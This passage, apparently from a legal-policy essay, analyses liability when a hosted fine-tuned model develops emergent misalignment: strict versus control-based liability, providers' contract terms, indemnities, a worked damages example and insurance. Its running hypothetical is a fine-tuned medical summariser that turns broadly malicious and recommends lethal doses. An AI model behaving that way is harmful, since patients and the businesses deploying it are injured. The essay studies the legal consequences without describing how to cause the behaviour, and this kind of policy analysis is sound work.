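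Supporters of strict liability would say that the price should reflect the risk. Strict liability also rewards a provider for finding better precautions before courts know about them. A provider that could prevent another $60 of harm by spending $10 would save money immediately, but under negligence it could wait until judges expected that precaution. This argument is strong in cases of emergent misalignment because the provider knows far more than any court about which tests work.

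Kahn's main worries are that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has, so people with claims against the bankrupt Character.AI may not recover all they are owed. It is particularly difficult for open-weight developers, who can't test each customer's fine-tune or charge for its risk. A provider that has to pay for every fault in a customer's medical summariser might build the summariser itself and keep the profit. It could also restrict fine-tuning to large customers, or to harmless tasks such as sorting email. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects more broadly that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy.

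Both sides claim to be protecting smaller firms. The Future of Life Institute complains that AI companies use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or repair the model. Strict liability for the provider would relieve those businesses of some of that liability, but they might lose access to fine-tuning or pay more for it. Customers who weren't liable would also have less reason to check their data.

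Strict liability for hosted fine-tuning is easiest to defend when an honest customer's model gives malicious answers on subjects outside the customer's training data. It is much harder to defend when the model repeats an error from that data.

### Liability that follows control

Most of these bills turn on whether the provider allowed the change or could have foreseen it. Zhang proposes a scheme specifically for fine-tuning, "capability reconfiguration liability", which would depend mainly on who had control. Its five elements would apply to the medical publisher and its provider roughly as follows:

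- **Control:** The publisher answers for the file and the tool, and the provider for the training method and the decision to release the model.
- **A continuing duty of care:** Both companies have to watch for problems throughout the life of the fine-tune, as well as on the day it goes live.
- **Separate liability for data:** The patient can sue the publisher over wrong doses in its abstracts without first settling whether the model was defective.
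- **Objective foreseeability:** A company is responsible for new abilities that a reasonable company would have expected, even if it never read the research.
- **Disclosure and records:** The companies have to reveal known risks and keep the evidence that a claimant would need.

Zhang also names four risks that fine-tuning creates: compounded bias, capabilities that spill over into other areas, a poor match between the model and its use, and fragmented liability. Spillover is the closest of these to emergent misalignment. The patient faces fragmented liability when the publisher and the provider blame each other.

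If liability depended on control, a careless publisher couldn't escape it just because the provider had authorised the fine-tuning job, which is a better result than the AI LEAD Act gives. A control test is also fairer to an open-weight developer that played no part in the fine-tuning. However, Zhang treats development, fine-tuning and deployment as separate stages, but a hosted provider takes part in all three. If too many passes through the data made the model malicious, for example, both companies had some control over the number of passes, and a court would still have to divide the loss between them. It could do so using the Future of Life Institute's factors, such as each company's access to information about the model.

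## What providers' contracts say about fine-tuned models

Courts and legislators are still working out who owes the patient compensation, but the provider and the publisher have already agreed how to share the cost. To use the service, the publisher accepts standard terms that make it bear most of the cost of an injury, mainly through an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's legal losses). The patient never agreed to these terms, so they don't limit the patient's claims against either company. The provider can recover only what the publisher is able to pay.

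### OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms

OpenAI's standard contract for businesses is its Services Agreement. The clauses discussed here come from the May 2025 version. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026 and has the same limits on damages, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and override the agreement where the two conflict.

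The nearest equivalent is *For Online Services*, part of Microsoft's Product Terms, as it stood in August 2026. A Microsoft code of conduct, revised in April 2025, adds duties for customers who build on its AI services.

| Subject | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer is responsible for all input and must have the rights to it | Customer must have the rights to everything it supplies |
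| Testing | Customer must judge whether output is accurate and suits its purpose | Customer must test its application thoroughly and continuously |
| Forbidden uses | Breaking the law, violating others' rights, bypassing safety measures | Harming or deceiving people; unsupervised decisions that could injure them |
| Inspection | OpenAI may use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse | Microsoft may run automated checks for violations |
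| Suspension | For a breach, a legal requirement or a credible risk of harm | For a breach, and only as far as necessary |
| Warranty | Service will match its documentation, and is otherwise "as is" | Previews are "as is"; the rest depends on the customer's licensing agreement |
| Cap on damages | Customer's payments over the previous 12 months, with exceptions | Depends on the customer's licensing agreement |
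| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its applications, its input, the output or its breaches | Claims from "High-Risk Use", with no cap |

Google and Amazon also put responsibility on the customer, and newer hosts use similar terms. Thinking Machines, an AI company, lets customers fine-tune its own models and other developers' models. In its undated *Service Terms of Use*, the company accepts "no responsibility or liability to you" for the creation of a fine-tuned model. "You" is the customer, so even as written, the clause doesn't affect the patient. The customer must also ensure that its data are "appropriate and sufficient" for fine-tuning. Read literally, this requirement would make the publisher responsible for foreseeing broad misalignment, which surprised researchers in 2025. Thinking Machines also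 lets customers download fine-tuned models, and it then loses most of the control that makes a hosted provider easier to sue.

A customer that fine-tunes a model its host didn't develop may have to accept the developer's terms as well as the host's. On Azure, Microsoft passes on conditions from Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. Under those conditions, a fine-tuned version counts as a derivative of the original, and a customer that breaks them automatically loses its licence.

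### The customer's promise to pay for injuries

Under the Services Agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses from any third-party claim related to the customer's application or to "Customer Content", which means input and output. The patient's claim relates to both the application and Customer Content, so the publisher would have to cover OpenAI's losses even though OpenAI's own computers generated the sentence. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business terms*, made the customer responsible for claims over its application and its input but didn't mention output.

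The publisher's promise to indemnify OpenAI doesn't expressly cover OpenAI's own negligence. California law governs the agreement for most customers outside Europe, and courts there, as in many other states, are reluctant to make one business pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it. If a jury found that OpenAI had carelessly skipped a test, the publisher could argue that its indemnity didn't cover OpenAI's share of the fault.

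Microsoft's contract leaves much less room for that argument. It defines "High-Risk Use" as any use in which an error or other failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical or environmental damage. The customer takes on the risk of such use and must cover any resulting claim, "including any claims based in strict liability or that Microsoft was negligent". No limit elsewhere in the contract applies to this obligation. A tool that summarises medical research for clinics almost certainly qualifies, because a wrong dose in a summary could kill a patient.

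Emergent misalignment makes the definition of high-risk use harder to apply. A cookery website's chatbot doesn't look like a high-risk use, but after bad training it might tell a bored user to try expired medicines. Microsoft could argue that an error in the model could always have caused serious injury, so the use was high-risk. The website's owner could reply that this reading would make every product that talks to the public a high-risk use, leaving the term meaningless. The owner has the better argument if nobody had told them that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on other subjects.

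OpenAI also says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and Microsoft says its services are no substitute for professional medical judgment. These general statements would do little to show that medical use was unforeseeable. OpenAI sells a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, and its terms tell users to apply their own judgment when making decisions about a patient.

In guidance on AI assurance, Microsoft says it "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration" on services like Azure AI. A patient who has to show that Microsoft took a substantial part in integrating the model could quote that sentence to a jury, though it doesn't promise that Microsoft will pay anyone.

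A powerful customer can get better terms. OpenAI's Services Agreement for US government agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI. Its cap on damages also doesn't apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. The missing indemnity shows that OpenAI can run its business without one, at least for some customers. It isn't evidence of what OpenAI thinks is fair, because federal agencies generally can't make open-ended promises to pay.

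### The provider's promise covers intellectual property

In return, OpenAI and Microsoft promise to protect customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. If the publisher's summariser reproduced a passage from a novel in GPT-4.1's original training data, the provider would normally defend the claim. Neither promise would protect the publisher if the summariser recommended a lethal dose.

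Even the intellectual property promise depends on the customer's data. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files that produced the output. Microsoft requires the customer to have sufficient rights to any data it used to customise the model. If the publisher trained on abstracts that belonged to another company, it would face that company's claim alone. OpenAI also excludes output if the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features, or combined the output with products from elsewhere. That last exclusion could cover many ordinary tools, including the publisher's search tool.

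For claims about the service itself, rather than its output, OpenAI excludes modifications by "any party other than OpenAI". The older terms named fine-tuning and the customer's training data, but the current wording may not cover a hosted fine-tune, because OpenAI carries out the training. The publisher, like the patient, could argue that the provider altered the model. OpenAI would then rely on a separate exclusion for claims arising from the customer's content, which would probably be enough if the training file caused the problem.

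It makes sense for providers to cover copyright, because they chose the original training data and know more than any customer about what is in it. The same reasoning supports indemnifying customers for broad misalignment, which providers also know more about. The difference in coverage may be commercial, since large customers worried about copyright and could ask for protection, whereas few publishers have heard of emergent misalignment.

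Microsoft's copyright promise also shows how a provider could tie protection to testing. To qualify under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer that builds on Azure OpenAI must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test its product for copied material, and fix any significant copying it finds. The customer must also keep a report of the results and give it to Microsoft if somebody brings a claim. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an August revision clarifies that customers must follow the safeguards even if they keep the default settings.

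A provider could similarly offer customers protection from injury claims in exchange for testing. The publisher would test its summariser on unrelated subjects and keep the results, and would be protected if the model later became broadly harmful. Microsoft's code of conduct currently requires thorough testing but doesn't offer this protection in return. Testing for copied text also wouldn't detect a dangerous dose in a summary.

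### What the publisher can recover

If a publisher loses its business over a malicious summariser, OpenAI's Services Agreement limits what it can recover from OpenAI. The agreement excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid OpenAI in the 12 months before the event. If the publisher had paid $3,000, it could recover at most $3,000. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so there is no limit on what the publisher could owe OpenAI under its own indemnity.

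Neither restriction applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which usually means something much worse than ordinary carelessness. A provider might meet that standard if it had seen a model recommend poison and kept serving it, but probably not if it had only used a weak test.

OpenAI also promises that its services will match the documentation in all material respects, and its fine-tuning guide describes a test in 13 categories before a model can go live. If OpenAI skipped that test, the publisher may have a claim for breach of warranty, subject to the same cap. The warranty doesn't help if OpenAI ran the test and it missed the fault, because the guide doesn't promise that a model which passes is safe.

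Customers who use beta or preview features have even less protection. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, and Microsoft provides previews "with all faults". On Microsoft's mid-2026 lists, every open-weight model that new customers could fine-tune was in preview.

A customer who pays Microsoft for expert help may still get no warranty on the work. Microsoft's standard consulting terms used to exclude only free work from warranty. SAMexpert reports that since 1 August 2026 they have also excluded paid work, including code and machine-learning models, unless the customer has a separate agreement. Microsoft still promises that its consultants will work with professional care. If they don't, it will redo the work or refund the price, provided the customer complains within 90 days. A fault that appears only when a doctor asks an unusual question could easily take longer to find.

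### Rights to inspect, suspend and delete

Providers' contracts give them enough access to customers' data to run safety checks, even though providers sometimes say the data are private. OpenAI's contract allows it to use a customer's content to provide the service, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Microsoft's allows it to run automated classifiers to detect breaches of its rules. Neither company could easily argue that its contract had prevented it from testing the publisher's model.

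OpenAI can't use a customer's content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, which could stop it from using real training files to build a better test. It could ask customers for permission and perhaps offer a discount to those who agree.

Providers have broad power to suspend a customer's access. OpenAI can do so when a customer's use creates a credible risk of harm to a third party, without notice if necessary, but it must keep the suspension narrow and restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. A provider that received a doctor's report of a lethal dose could therefore stop the model immediately without breaking its contract. Microsoft can suspend access only if a customer breaks its rules, but these forbid using its AI services in any way that can harm people. An innocent publisher whose model had become harmful would probably be in breach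 without knowing it.

Ending the contract can also lead to the loss of evidence. OpenAI promises to delete a customer's content within 30 days of termination unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. If a publisher cancelled its account after an accident, OpenAI could therefore delete the training file within 30 days, and the patient's lawyer would have to act before that happened.

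### Claims the contract can't bar

The patient didn't agree to the contract between OpenAI and the publisher, so its liability cap, disclaimer and arbitration requirement don't prevent the patient from suing both companies in court for the full loss. European law also forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. The Services Agreement gives no rights to third parties, so the patient can't enforce the publisher's duty to evaluate output. A jury could still treat that duty as evidence that OpenAI expected the publisher to check the model.

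Deciding the claims in different forums could produce inconsistent results. A jury might assign 30% of the fault to OpenAI, and an arbitrator later deciding the indemnity dispute between OpenAI and the publisher might take a different view of what each had done wrong.

OpenAI might also prefer to forgo the indemnity and defend itself. Under the Services Agreement, whoever pays for a claim has sole control of the defence and chooses the lawyers, so OpenAI would have to let a small publisher run a case that could set a precedent for the whole AI industry. OpenAI could take part with its own lawyers at its own expense, and the publisher couldn't agree to a settlement that made OpenAI admit liability, but those protections might not be enough.

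### A $10 million award

Suppose the patient wins $10 million, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the provider and 70% on the publisher. The publisher has agreed to indemnify the provider in full but has only $1 million in assets.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $10 million from the provider. The provider then claims $10 million from the publisher but recovers at most $1 million, so it pays at least $9 million, three times its share of the fault.

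The indemnity adds nothing here. Without it, the provider could still usually ask the publisher to contribute its 70% share, or $7 million. If the publisher can pay *A* million dollars, the provider recovers

- the smaller of 7 and *A* without an indemnity
- the smaller of 10 and *A* with one.

When *A* is 1, both figures are $1 million. The indemnity makes a difference only if the publisher can pay more than $7 million, and then it is worth at most $3 million. A provider gets the least from the indemnity when its customers are small businesses.

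If each company pays only its own share, the provider owes $3 million and the publisher $7 million. The patient collects $3 million from the provider and at most $1 million from the publisher, leaving at least $6 million unpaid.

Although the contract can't bar the patient's claim, its indemnity can make this shortfall worse. The provider may ask the publisher to repay its $3 million, and so compete with the patient for the same $1 million. If a bankruptcy court ranked the two claims equally, the patient and the provider would split the money 70 to 30, in proportion to the patient's unpaid $7 million and the provider's $3 million. The patient would get $700,000 from the publisher instead of $1 million, and would be $6.3 million short.

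California combines the two rules in most negligence cases. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If $6 million of the award were for economic losses, the provider would owe that amount plus 30% of the other $4 million, or $7.2 million. The patient would get at most $8.2 million.

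A provider indemnified by a customer with little money still has a reason to test the model, because it knows it will bear most of a large loss itself. A full indemnity from a wealthy customer weakens that reason.

### What insurance would change

Liability insurance adds to the money available. The table assumes that the publisher's policy covers both its own liability and its indemnity to the provider. Where each company owes only its share, the table also assumes that the patient collects from the publisher before the provider does.

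| Publisher's insurance | Provider's final cost, joint and several liability | Patient receives, separate shares | Provider's final cost, separate shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| $5 million | $4 million | $9 million | $3 million |
| $9 million | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing |

Under joint and several liability, the patient gets the full $10 million in every row, and the publisher's insurance mainly protects the provider. If each company pays only its share, the first few million dollars of that insurance go to the patient, so states that have abolished joint and several liability have more reason to want customers insured.

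The provider could require its customers to buy insurance, as landlords and construction companies often do. OpenAI's Services Agreement doesn't require it. A sensible requirement would depend on the use, with substantial cover for a medical tool and none for a program that sorts email. If one medical fine-tune in 1,000 led to an award like this, a policy that paid $9 million would cost at least $9,000 for each job, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Some small publishers could afford that, but others would give up.

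An ordinary insurance policy may not cover the patient's injury from a wrong dose. General liability policies often exclude professional advice, and policies for technology or publishing businesses often exclude bodily injury. Some policies also exclude liability that a business takes on by contract, as it does in an indemnity, and insurers can exclude AI altogether. A publisher should ask its insurer whether its policy covers injuries from a fine-tuned model. Insurance seldom covers deliberate harm, so a malicious customer's policy would probably pay nothing.

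Insurance can also reduce the publisher's and the provider's reasons to be careful, since the insurer pays. The insurer can counter this by charging less for a model that has passed a good test, or by refusing to cover one that hasn't. It would need the provider's help to judge the risk. A provider that shared detailed test results, rather than only a pass or fail, would make its customers cheaper to insure.

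The hardest risk to insure is a fault that many customers share. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. But if one provider's training method made 100 medical tools malicious in the same month, and each led to a $9 million payment, the insurers would owe $900 million at once. They might limit their total exposure to any one provider, which would leave some customers without cover. The provider could instead buy a single policy for all its customers' fine-tunes or set aside its own money. It has the best information for estimating how much it would need.
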